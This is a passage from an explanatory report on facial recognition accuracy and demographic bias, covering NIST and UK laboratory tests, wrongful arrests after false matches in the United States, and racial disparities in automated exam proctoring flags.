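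Real scans are not independent, however, because a pupil who resembles someone on the watchlist on Monday will still resemble them on Tuesday. In the Corsight test at a threshold of 55, three people caused all seven false alerts. The school's expected total would stay at 81 false alerts, but a few pupils might account for most of them.

The simple formula also assumes that a passer-by is equally likely to match anyone on the list, but people are much more likely to match others of their own sex, age and ethnic origin. NIST (2022) therefore uses a separate false match rate between the passer-by's group and each group on the list, multiplies each rate by the number of listed people in that group, and adds up the results. A Black teenage girl would have a lower risk of a false match if the school's watchlist consisted mostly of white men than if it contained many young Black women.

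Some algorithms do not follow either formula. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST's first large study of demographic differences, found several algorithms whose false alerts hardly increased with the size of the database. A buyer would have to test such a product on a database of realistic size, because its results for single pairs of faces don't predict how it will perform.

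### Gender Shades and the test on Congress

Two tests from 2018 did much to persuade the public that facial recognition is biased. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They had commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classify each person as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru also found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one standard collection of test photographs and 86.2 per cent of another.

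*Gender Shades* tested software that guesses a person's gender. None of these programs compared one face with another, so the study did not measure false matches and can't show how often a police search picks out the wrong person. Grother and colleagues complained that people widely cited such results against facial recognition, which works differently. The study is good evidence against gender-guessing software, and it gave researchers a reason to check whether software that identifies people had similar problems.

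The ACLU tested identification with Rekognition, the Amazon software that Fight for the Future later tried on UCLA's athletes and staff. The ACLU compared photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots, at a cost of $12.33, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*. Snow (2018) reported in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* that the software falsely matched 28 members with people whom police had arrested. Six of the 28 belonged to the Congressional Black Caucus, according to the ACLU.

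Just over 5 per cent of the members had a false match, although the software made more than 13 million comparisons and got only about one in 480,000 wrong. As in the imaginary school, a small error rate produced a noticeable number of errors because the software searched a long list of faces.

Connecticut Public (2018) reported that people of colour made up 39 per cent of the false matches but 20 per cent of Congress. This means about one in ten members of colour were falsely matched, compared with about one in 25 white members. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but some of it could come from the mugshots rather than the algorithm. If people of colour were over-represented in the mugshots, members of colour would have had more chances to match someone who looked like them.

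Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80 per cent, which the company considered suitable for photographs of hot dogs or chairs but not for identifying people. It recommended 95 per cent instead, according to Courthouse News. A higher threshold would have reduced the false matches, but the ACLU's choice was reasonable because a police force that left the settings alone would have got the same results. The test shows how Rekognition performed at its default setting in 2018, but gives little indication of the best it could do.

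### Where "up to 100 times" comes from

The figure of 100 comes from a 2019 NIST study, which was far larger than either of these tests. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American mugshots, visa files, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings.

They found that false match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Missed match rates varied much less, usually by a factor below three. The widest gaps appeared in verification, or one-to-one comparison. In the high-quality photographs from immigration applications, false matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among people born in Eastern Europe. Rates differed between countries by a factor of up to 100. Women had two to five times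 as many false matches as men.

The bill's sponsors changed this finding in several ways. The finding compared people born in different countries, not white Americans with Americans of other races. It mostly concerned verification, whereas the sponsors spoke of people being "incorrectly identified" and were worried about an app that immigration officers use to identify strangers. The sponsors' comparison with white men may come from campaigners' reading of the detailed results. Privacy SOS, a campaign site, says most of the algorithms produced between 10 and 100 times as many false matches for Black women as for white men. Those two groups differ in both race and sex, and the figure does not apply to Black men or to Asian people in general.

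The pattern also varied by developer. Several algorithms from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, in some cases lower than for white faces. In American mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates, and rates were also raised for Black and Asian people.

To test identification, NIST searched 1.6 million mugshots from an FBI database. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports more false matches for African American women, but not with every algorithm, and says the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. With some algorithms, the differences in false matches were too small for NIST to detect. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* uses this result to argue that bias is not inherent in the technology, and names six suppliers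 whose algorithms had undetectable differences. The study supports that argument, but a police force benefits only if it buys one of those suppliers' algorithms.

"Up to 100 times" therefore fairly describes the worst verification algorithms of 2019, but not facial recognition in general.

### NIST's current results

NIST now publishes its identification results as a ranking, which it updates as developers submit new algorithms. Its December 2025 explanation describes a test in which algorithms search for 858,098 good photographs in a database of 727,975 border pictures. All the people pictured are adults born in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa or Eastern Europe.

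The gap between demographic groups varies widely among the algorithms NIST highlights. One falsely matches East Asian women about 200 times as often as Eastern European women, and another falsely matches West African women about 19 times as often as Eastern European women. With a third, no group's false match rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women.

The uneven database distorts these ratios. It contains about 94,000 East Asian women and 28,000 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman has over three times as many chances to match someone of her own group as an Eastern European woman does. If the simple formula holds, the ratio for East Asian women would fall from 200 to about 60 in a database with equal numbers from each group. The ratio for West African women, who number fewer than 11,000 in the database, would rise from 19 to about 50. For this reason, NIST warns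 against applying the figures to other databases.

Ratios as large as the one the bill's sponsors cited therefore still exist, in both identification and verification. But they occur in particular algorithms, while the best products have much smaller gaps and keep improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, came first in most of NIST's identification tests that August, including a search of 12 million people's mugshots. Its entry made over 40 per cent fewer errors than its 2025 entry in searches that compared visa photographs with border pictures.

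### Tests of the algorithms British police use

NIST tests algorithms that developers submit, which may not be the ones police have installed. The National Physical Laboratory tests products that British police use or plan to use. It adds about 180,000 custody photographs to the database, with equal numbers from each of six groups defined by sex and ethnicity, so that uneven group sizes don't distort the comparison.

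*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. At the default threshold of 0.6, the live system recognised 89 per cent of the people it was looking for. With a watchlist of 10,000, it would have raised a false alert for about one in 6,000 people not on it. At this setting, seven people had false matches against the full database. Four were Asian and three were Black, although white people made 45 per cent of the passes by the camera. This imbalance was not statistically significant. At a lower threshold of 0.56, 33 people had false matches and 22 of them were Black, a statistically significant imbalance. The same imbalance probably exists at 0.6, but seven people were too few for the test to establish it.

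Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) summarised the result by noting that some settings produce no statistically significant difference between groups. That is true, and the police have good reason to use those settings, but it is a weaker claim than saying the differences have disappeared.

In December 2025 the Home Office released two further reports, listed on its *Facial recognition technology tests* page. The first, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), tested the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database for suspects. The table compares its results with those for Corsight's live system. All the figures are for a database of about 180,000 faces. The false match figures give the share of searches (Cognitec) or walks past the camera (Corsight) that produced a false match.

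| | Cognitec, threshold 0.8 | Cognitec, threshold 0.9 | Corsight, threshold 45 | Corsight, threshold 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches found | 99.0% | 91.9% | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| False matches, everyone | 2.7% | 0% | 1.20% | 0.17% |
| White people | 0.04% | 0% | 0.12% | 0% |
| Asian people | 4.0% | 0% | 0.71% | 0.10% |
| Black people | 5.5% | 0% | 3.52% | 0.54% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 0% | 5.02% | 0.83% |
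| People aged 12 to 20 | 3.3% | 0% | 0.30% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the Cognitec software falsely matched Black people more than 100 times as often as white people. The exact ratio is unreliable because the white figure probably reflects a single false match, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The problem mostly affected women, and the rate for Black men was only 0.4 per cent.

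Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false matches but created a gap in correct matches. The software then found 98 per cent of Asian people who were in the database, 91 per cent of white people and 87 per cent of Black people. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained that a stricter setting produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the less accurate one.

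The second report, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), tested the algorithm chosen for the Home Office's new matching service. Over a wide range of thresholds, the algorithm found the right person in all 3,513 searches for people in the database and produced no false matches, so error rates did not differ between groups. This is the best evidence for Parker's claim, because it shows that the Home Office could replace a badly biased system with one that made no errors on the same photographs.

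### Results for children

Schools would mostly scan children, but most tests concentrate on adults. Grother and colleagues found that verification produced more false matches for children than for middle-aged adults, especially for the youngest children. NIST's current identification test does not include anyone under 18.

The British tests included cadets as young as 12, but the results group ages 12 to 20 together. They do not show that teenagers have more false matches than young adults. With Corsight's software at a threshold of 45, the false-match rate was 0.30 per cent for people aged 12 to 20 and 3.23 per cent for those aged 21 to 29. Cognitec's software also had a lower rate for the youngest group than for people in their twenties, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the laboratory lowered the threshold for Idemia's software until false matches appeared, the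 rates were 4.6 per cent for the youngest group and 8.2 per cent for people in their twenties.

In the NeoFace test, the cameras missed younger people more often, recognising 84 per cent of those under 21 and 90 per cent of older people. But almost all the youngest volunteers had attended on the most crowded day. Mansfield concluded that taller people had probably hidden some of them from the camera, which could also happen in a school corridor.

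No British test covers children of primary school age, although Karnataka and other places want to use facial recognition to take these children's attendance. An attendance database consists largely of children of about the same age from one area, so each child has many similar faces to be confused with, and it may include twins. The Cognitec software never confused the one pair of identical twins in its test, but it gave them scores as high as it usually gives to two pictures of one person.

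Tests that use photographs taken on one or two days can't show how well a system recognizes children as they grow. A school would have to retake students' pictures regularly, and nobody has established how often.

### How accuracy can improve while the gap remains

A falling error rate does not necessarily narrow the relative gap between groups. Suppose an old algorithm makes one false match per million comparisons for white people and ten per million for Black people, and a new version cuts both rates by 90 per cent. A vendor can truthfully advertise a large improvement, but campaigners can still correctly object that Black people are ten times as likely as white people to be falsely matched.

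In the Corsight results, raising the threshold from 45 to 55 also cut the false match rate by about 85 per cent, both overall and for Black people. The rate for Black people was about three times the overall rate at both settings, although the figures at 55 depend on only three people.

The National Physical Laboratory calls a system equitable if error rates are equal across groups or if the gap has negligible consequences in practice. At a threshold of 50, it judged the Corsight system inequitable with a watchlist of 18,000 but equitable with one of 1,800. The shorter list would reduce false alerts for Black women from about one in 375 to one in 3,700, which meets a police guideline of fewer than one in 1,000. The ratio of false alert rates between the groups would be the same with either list.

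This is a reasonable standard for one deployment, because a very small risk multiplied by three is still very small. It is less reassuring for a city that scans millions of people, since the number of false alerts grows with the number of scans. A police force could also lose the benefit of a better algorithm by using a longer watchlist.

NIST attributes persistent gaps to algorithms that give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from some groups, possibly because developers trained them on too few faces from those groups. Developers have also had little incentive to correct this. In 2019 Grother and colleagues wrote that the main incentive for companies in NIST's tests was to reduce missed matches overall. They planned to report results in a way that would push developers to make false match rates equal across groups. The results for the Chinese algorithms and the six suppliers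 with undetectable differences suggest that developers can narrow the gaps when they try.

Users also have to install the improved versions. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the Police National Database was running software from 2020 when the National Physical Laboratory tested it in 2025, although Cognitec had updated the software several times since. Grother's 2026 slides show how much one American developer's algorithms have improved since 2017 and list the use of old algorithms as a risk. Parker's phrase "mostly a solved problem" fits the best products much better than the software police forces have been running.

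### Why laboratory results may not carry over

Most of these tests use better photographs than police or schools usually have. NIST's 2019 study included no pictures from the internet or surveillance video. For the British tests of database searches, staff generally took another photograph if the first was blurred or the person's eyes were shut, which police can't do with a dark still from a shop's security camera. Mansfield warned that software that made no errors on the British test pictures might do worse on poor ones.

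Poor images mainly cause missed matches, and can change whom the software misses. In NIST's study, Black people had the lowest rate of missed matches in mugshots, which photographers take under standard lighting. In hurried pictures at border crossings, the software missed people born in Africa and the Caribbean more often. Underexposed photographs of dark-skinned people are one known cause of such errors, so better cameras and lighting could help, though they would do less to prevent false matches, which occur even in excellent photographs.

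Poor images can also cause false matches. During the NeoFace test, Mansfield relaxed the settings that determine which faces are clear enough to compare. The live system then recognised 89 per cent of people instead of 85 per cent, but some of the extra images were poor and more likely to match the wrong person. The false match rate rose from 0.25 to 0.30 per cent.

The live tests took place on real streets but may still have been too favourable. The volunteers knew not to look down at their phones, and the system searched for them using photographs taken the same day. University of Cambridge researchers tested Essex Police's Corsight cameras in the street at a threshold of 55. The system identified just over half of the people on the watchlist, compared with 89 per cent in the National Physical Laboratory's test at the same threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume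 Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. False matches were extremely rare.

Essex Police nevertheless paused their cameras because the Cambridge study found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people than others, as Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The difference was in correct matches. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) notes that both studies found the software best at recognising Black men, though the difference was statistically significant only in the Cambridge study. On this evidence, a wanted Black man was more likely to be caught than a wanted white man, but innocent Black passers-by did not face more false alerts.

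The tests also used a much smaller database than the one searched in actual use. The Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, about 105 times as many as the test database. At a threshold of 0.85, the Cognitec software had a false match in 0.2 per cent of test searches. If the simple formula holds, the same setting would produce a false match in about a fifth of searches of the full database.

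### Who is at risk in a police search

A false alert from a live camera mainly affects the passer-by, whom an officer may stop. It can also affect the person on the watchlist, because the system may record them as having been somewhere they never went.

In a retrospective search, the person at risk is someone in the database whose face resembles the suspect's. The National Physical Laboratory tested whose photographs the Cognitec software returned when it searched for people who weren't in the database. In searches for equal numbers of people from each group, without a threshold, Black women made up 20 per cent of the top results and white men 13 per cent. With a threshold of 0.7, the shares were 37 and 4 per cent. The threshold made the imbalance worse but removed about two-thirds of the false results, so Black women appeared less often than they had without it.

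The mix of suspects can matter more than the algorithm. When the laboratory adjusted the results at the same threshold to match the mix of people police arrest, white men made up 29 per cent of the top results and Black women 9 per cent. Black men made up 16 per cent, although they account for about 9 per cent of arrests in the figures the laboratory used.

Grother and colleagues point out that when investigators set no threshold, every search for someone who isn't in the database produces false candidates, whatever the algorithm's error rate. A human reviewer has to reject them all, and studies have found that people vary widely in how well they compare unfamiliar faces.

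## How a false match leads to a wrongful arrest or accusation

When a facial recognition search returns the wrong person, an investigator, a witness or a judge can still catch the mistake. Most American police forces that use the technology rely on these checks, and tell officers to treat a result as a lead that needs other evidence. In the known wrongful arrests, the checks failed, often because they repeated the software's comparison of faces.

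### Robert Williams in Detroit

In October 2018 a shoplifter took several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The footage was poorly lit, the thief's hat obscured his face and he never looked directly at the camera, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024). Detroit police sent a blurry still to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned the photograph from Robert Williams's expired driving licence as a possible match, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

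Jennifer Coulson, a trained image examiner for the state, had picked Williams out of hundreds of candidates. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) quotes her 2023 deposition: "I loved his facial hair growth pattern, the thickness of his lips". The resemblance may well have been real. The software had ranked millions of faces by their likeness to the thief, so anyone near the top of the list probably shared some features with him.

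Police then showed a six-person line-up that included Williams's photograph to a security contractor who had not been in the store that day. She had seen only the same grainy footage, according to the ACLU's *The Computer Got it Wrong*, so she could only repeat the examiner's comparison. Nobody checked where Williams had been at the time, when he was driving home from work outside Detroit.

Officers arrested him in January 2020 in front of his wife and two children and held him for 30 hours. His was the first such case to become public in the United States. Detroit settled his lawsuit for $300,000 in June 2024 and agreed to restrict arrests that follow a face search (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The city must also audit every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, according to the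 ACLU's (2024) summary of the settlement. Police must inform the prosecutor if the only evidence was a match, or a match and a line-up.

### A poor picture and a precise number

In August 2024, a deputy arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Dillon, a commercial crabber, lives more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. The ACLU sued on his behalf in June 2026. Its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of how a false match leads to an arrest, although it gives only one side and its allegations still have to be tested in court.

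According to the complaint, an officer used his phone to photograph a computer screen showing the restaurant's security footage. The suspect's face was turned away from the camera and partly in shadow. The lead investigator sent neighbouring forces stills instead of the video, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through a facial recognition program. The investigator's notes record the sergeant's answer as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

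The figure was a similarity score, not a probability. The complaint alleges that the sergeant never told the investigator how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored. If five other men had scored 92, the investigator would have had six similar faces and little reason to prefer Dillon's. Florida's main police face database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, enough for a search to find close lookalikes even when the culprit isn't in it.

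### Why a human reviewer may not catch the error

People are poor at telling apart strangers who look alike, and reviewing the results of a face search requires them to do this. The ACLU's complaint in the Dillon case cites average error rates of about 30 per cent for professional facial examiners on simulated searches. These errors can include rejecting the right person as well as picking an innocent one. The rate is still high for trained specialists, and in many forces the reviewer is a detective with no such training.

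Knowing what the computer chose can also sway the reviewer, a tendency called automation bias. The Post describes a 2012 study by a neuroscientist at University College London, who gave fingerprint examiners computer-generated lists of possible matches. The examiners were more likely to wrongly declare a match when the print appeared near the top of the list. The study did not test faces, but face searches also produce ranked lists, and a score such as 93 per cent might sway a reviewer further.

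According to Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University, nobody has independently measured how accurate the whole process is when officers use a real surveillance image and choose from a real list of possible matches. Laboratory error rates for the software therefore don't show how often the software and an officer together will pick the wrong person.

Some officers missed obvious differences between the suspect and the person matched. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, by ACLU lawyers Yu and Wessler, notes that Michael Oliver of Detroit had full tattoo sleeves, that Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and that Trevis Williams of New York was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Dillon says he told the investigator by phone that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose, and he recalls the investigator replying, "I'm convinced it's you."

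### Why a lookalike misleads a witness

A photo line-up usually consists of one suspect and five "fillers", people known to be innocent. If police suspect a man because he owns the getaway car, a witness who picks him out provides new evidence, because owning the car has nothing to do with his face. But if facial recognition software suggested him, he is in the line-up because he looks like the culprit. Police choose fillers who look like him, so the fillers usually resemble the culprit less than he does. An honest witness with an imperfect memory is then likely to pick him, even if he is innocent.

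An invented example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a witness would pick the real culprit 60 times in 100, an innocent car owner 10 times in 100, and an innocent lookalike 50 times in 100. An identification then multiplies the odds that police have the right man by six when the suspect is a car owner, but by only 1.2 when he is a lookalike. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability of guilt rises to 86 per cent in the first case and 55 per cent in the second.

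Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post that a lookalike may be so similar that many people couldn't tell the difference: "Of course they're going to pick him." A federal court accepted the same reasoning in Woodruff's case in 2025. Yu and Wessler count at least seven people police wrongly arrested after such a line-up.

In Dillon's case, police showed the photographs to the restaurant's manager more than two months after the incident. She had been busy that night and had not heard everything the man said to the girl, but she knew him as a regular customer. She wrote that she was "100% percent sure" of her choice. Police never showed the photographs to the girl.

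Officers can compound a false match by steering the witness. In St. Louis, transit police were looking for a man who had beaten a security guard. They ran facial recognition software on an image in which a hood and a surgical mask hid much of the man's face, and it suggested Christopher Gatlin. The guard had a brain injury and said he remembered almost nothing. Body-camera footage shows him putting Gatlin's photograph on the discard pile and pointing to another man. A detective urged him to picture both men in a stocking cap, and he switched to Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. Prosecutors dropped the case in March 2024, after a judge watched the footage and excluded the identification.

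### What the judge doesn't hear

Before signing an arrest warrant, a judge must find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the person committed the crime. The judge normally sees only what the police submit. The warrant application for Dillon presented the 93 per cent match and the manager's choice as two pieces of evidence that agreed. According to the complaint, the application left out that the culprit was a regular customer, that Dillon lived hundreds of miles away and denied everything, and that licence plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county around that date.

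When Maryland police sought a warrant for Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who had never been to Maryland, they did not mention that her name had come from a face search. In December 2019 someone impersonated a customer at a SunTrust bank branch and withdrew money. A bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The bank passed the name to Montgomery County police without saying who had run the search or how.

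One detective wrote in an email that he did not know how the bank had identified Williams and would need a "separate verification", according to a letter to the county's police chief from the ACLU (2026). Nobody appears to have followed this up. A second detective compared photographs of Williams and the suspect, decided that they showed the same woman, and told the court only that the bank's investigator had "developed Williams as the suspect".

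The bank gave two other Maryland counties even less information, telling them that the woman in its pictures was Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery County case. Montgomery County's suspicion helped to justify that of the other two, and one unexplained search led to charges in all three. Guards at an Oklahoma military base found the warrant during a routine identity check in June 2021, while Williams was helping her daughter with a food delivery. She spent six months in jails in two states before prosecutors dropped the last charges. Facebook posts that placed her in Oklahoma at the time of the fraud could have cleared her at the start.

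Williams has not sued, because the time limit for a malicious prosecution claim has passed. In April 2026, the ACLU sent the three police departments letters that its *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest* describes as administrative complaints. The ACLU asks for public apologies and a ban on relying on face searches run by outsiders.

Courts have begun to examine what officers leave out of warrant applications. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to continue his lawsuit against a detective in the town of Florence over an arrest for cheque fraud. The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge saw good reason to think the court would have refused the warrant if the detective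 had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling does not decide whether he is liable.

### How many cases there are

The ACLU's April 2026 list names 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after a false match. By June, the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the count at 15. The addition appears to be Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, whom the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office held for nearly three months over a car theft. Osorio's case and another from Jacksonville, which Payne (2026) describes in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, bring the total to at least 17.

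The April list gives no figures by race. Yu and Wessler write that "most" of the 14 people were Black, meaning at least eight, and that Kimberlee Williams and several others were white. The share was higher in the Post's January 2025 count, where seven of the eight people were Black. The eighth, Jason Vernau, was white, and the software had identified him correctly.

One would expect this pattern if police used algorithms that produce more false matches for Black people, as some algorithms do. But the list is too short to separate that cause from others, such as whom police search for and whose photographs they hold. Three of the 14 arrests were in Detroit, a mostly Black city, and all three people were Black.

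The growing total also doesn't show that wrongful arrests are becoming more common. Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to become public, and Gatlin's took more than three, so more arrests from recent years may still come to light. Many may never become public. The Post found that only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure of the technology's use, and police often write in reports only that a suspect "has been identified".

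Calculating how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest requires the number of searches and the outcome of each. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) comes closest to providing a total, with records of more than 1,000 investigations over four years from departments in 15 states. Dividing the known wrongful arrests by that number would be meaningless, because many of those arrests happened in other departments and nobody has checked all the investigations for mistakes.

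The Post's 2025 investigation provides better evidence about police habits. The Post identified 75 departments that used facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that had led to arrests. Only 23 gave enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of those 23 had arrested at least one person without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against the departments' own rules.

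An uncorroborated arrest can still be of the right person. Florence, where Osorio was arrested, was one of the 15 departments. It made four uncorroborated arrests, and one of those four people pleaded guilty. The 23 departments may also differ from those that kept poor records or refused to share them. Still, the investigation shows that officers in many places skip the step that is supposed to catch false matches.

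### Accusations by companies, and without an arrest

The first accusation often comes from a business. In Reno, Nevada, an officer arrested Jason Killinger in 2023 after a casino's system flagged him. The officer has since testified that the arrest needed corroboration and had none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. Vernau spent three days in jail because a bank in Miami gave police the wrong clip. A more accurate algorithm would not have helped him, because he was the man in the picture, cashing a legitimate $1,500 cheque on the day someone else cashed a fraudulent one for $36,000.

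An accusation can still do harm after prosecutors withdraw it. Dillon's police photograph stayed online after his case ended, and the county took it down only when a television reporter intervened. Acquaintances still ask him about the charge. The man in Payne's article, a supermarket assistant manager whom she calls Nick, was falsely accused of trying to entice a 13-year-old girl online. A court separated him from his daughter, and a police report remained even after a judge ordered it expunged.

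Much less is known about people whom a shop, venue or school wrongly stops without involving the police. They have no charge to contest and no court file for a reporter to request, and they may never learn that software flagged them. The arrest cases therefore don't show how common these accusations are.

### Whether the software or the police were at fault

Police and the biometrics industry mostly blame the investigations for wrongful arrests. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* cites lax police work. T.K. Waters, the sheriff of Jacksonville, said that if an officer offered him a face match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office". The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, which runs Florida's face database, said that results "are never 'matches'" and that the officer in Dillon's case had been wrong to rely on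 one.

Much of this is true. A phone record, an alibi or a look at a suspect's tattoos would have cleared most of these people. Investigators of the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol used facial recognition but also gathered location data and social media posts.

Yet each agency tends to assume that someone else will check the match. The Michigan State Police said it relied on investigators to corroborate its leads. Jacksonville Beach police said the decision to seek a warrant belonged to the state attorney. Waters's own office had sent the "93% match", apparently without a warning that it was only a lead.

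Campaigners answer that the rules already required corroboration and officers ignored them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation cited the Post's findings as another reason to ban police use. The findings are strong evidence that telling officers to treat a match as a lead is not enough. They are weaker evidence against stricter rules, because many of the existing rules were vague. The order in Jacksonville Beach required officers to make their own "identity determination" but did not define the term, so an officer could have thought a line-up was enough. Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a match and a line-up.

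Police arrested innocent people because witnesses misidentified them long before facial recognition software was available. The National Registry of Exonerations has recorded 986 exonerations since 1989 that involved a mistaken identification, more than a quarter of the total. But a detective showing a witness local mugshots probably wouldn't have come across Dillon or Kimberlee Williams, who lived hundreds of miles from the crimes. A search of millions of photographs can make anyone in the database a suspect, including people police would otherwise have had no reason to investigate.

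## Automated exam proctoring and the campaign to ban it

Automated exam proctoring monitors students through their own webcams and, even without facial recognition, can cast suspicion on people whose identity nobody doubts. The pandemic made it common. An April 2020 poll by the non-profit Educause found that 54 per cent of higher education institutions were using remote proctoring software, according to Insight Into Diversity's *Students Raise Concerns About Equity and Privacy of Online Exam Technology*.

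### From log-in to human review

Suppose a student takes a chemistry exam on her laptop in her bedroom. Products differ, and teachers can switch many functions off, but a closely monitored exam goes roughly like this:

1. She shows the webcam her face and her student card, and a person or a program checks that she is the right student.
2. She turns the camera around the room, so that a reviewer can look for notes, extra screens or other people.
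3. The program locks her browser to the exam page. Some products also close other applications, clear any text she has copied or cut off the internet.
4. While she works, the software checks that one face, and only one, is in view.
5. It also tracks her head and eye movements, the noise in the room, and her typing, copying and pasting.
6. It turns these measurements into a score or a priority rating.
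7. Her teacher or another reviewer looks at the recording, often only at the parts that the software flagged, and decides whether to take the matter further.

The identity check uses facial recognition only when a program does the checking. Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022), in *Watching the watchers*, reverse-engineered four exam programs that American law schools and bar examiners use. The most popular, Examplify, compares the student's face with a stored photograph before the exam and can silently repeat the comparison at intervals to check that nobody has taken her place. Two of the other programs did not use the webcam.

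The fourth step needs only face detection, and software can follow a student's gaze without identifying the student. A vendor can therefore truthfully say that its product does not use facial recognition, even if it monitors a student's face for three hours. A ban limited to software that identifies people would not cover such a product. New York's rules would probably stop a high school from using facial recognition to check pupils' identity before an exam, but not from checking whether a face was present. One common flag is hard to classify. Respondus Monitor can report a "different person in frame", and it is difficult to see how it could do so without comparing faces in some way.

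Proctorio, another widely used program, gives each recording a suspicion level from 0 to 100, according to *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021). By default, a level up to 35 is low and a level of 60 or more is high. The teacher decides how much weight to give each kind of behaviour and can change the settings even after the exam. Proctorio also counts "abnormalities", meaning behaviour that differs from the group's average, so a student can stand out by typing or moving unusually without breaking any rule.

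The next steps vary by institution. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Online Proctoring* describes a fairly formal procedure, in which reviewers only identify possible fraud and report it to the examination board, which investigates and decides. Elsewhere, the teacher who set the exam may review, investigate and decide alone.

### How many cheats the software catches

Bergmans and colleagues tested Proctorio by paying 30 computer science students at the University of Twente, in the Netherlands, to sit a mock exam. They asked six to cheat, mainly using technical methods the students devised themselves, and five to act nervously. The other 19 behaved normally.

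Proctorio flagged none of the six cheats as suspicious. Staff who reviewed the recordings without knowing the students' assigned roles caught one of the cheats and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students. Proctorio recorded an irregular screen resolution for some of the cheats, but also for many honest students. The researchers then adjusted the settings using their knowledge of who had cheated, and three of the six still went undetected.

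Six cheaters is a very small sample, since software that caught four in ten would still miss all six about one time in 20. The volunteers also knew more about computers than most students do. But an earlier informal test also found that Proctorio could hardly ever detect paper notes, and a laptop camera does not show what a student holds below chest height. Room scans were often too blurred to help. A Proctorio spokesperson referred Motherboard, Vice's technology site, to three other studies with larger samples.

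Proctorio did not flag any of the honest students as suspicious either, including those who deliberately acted nervous. A larger American study of a different program had less reassuring results for honest students.

### Which students it flags

Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues (2022), in *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, examined what Respondus Monitor reported about 357 students at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020. The students were taking real exams in four large science courses. The researchers graded each student's skin tone from a photograph and compared the groups:

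| Average per student | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags of all kinds | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of the exam under a flag | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |
| Share of the exam with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

Men and women had similar numbers of flags overall, but the 24 women with darker skin fared worst and were 5.6 times as likely to be flagged as women with lighter skin.

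To find out whether behaviour explained the gap, the researchers watched the 298 recordings that were still available. They found no significant differences between the groups in apparent cheating, noise or moving out of view. But they did not count how often each student left the frame, so they could not check the flags one by one.

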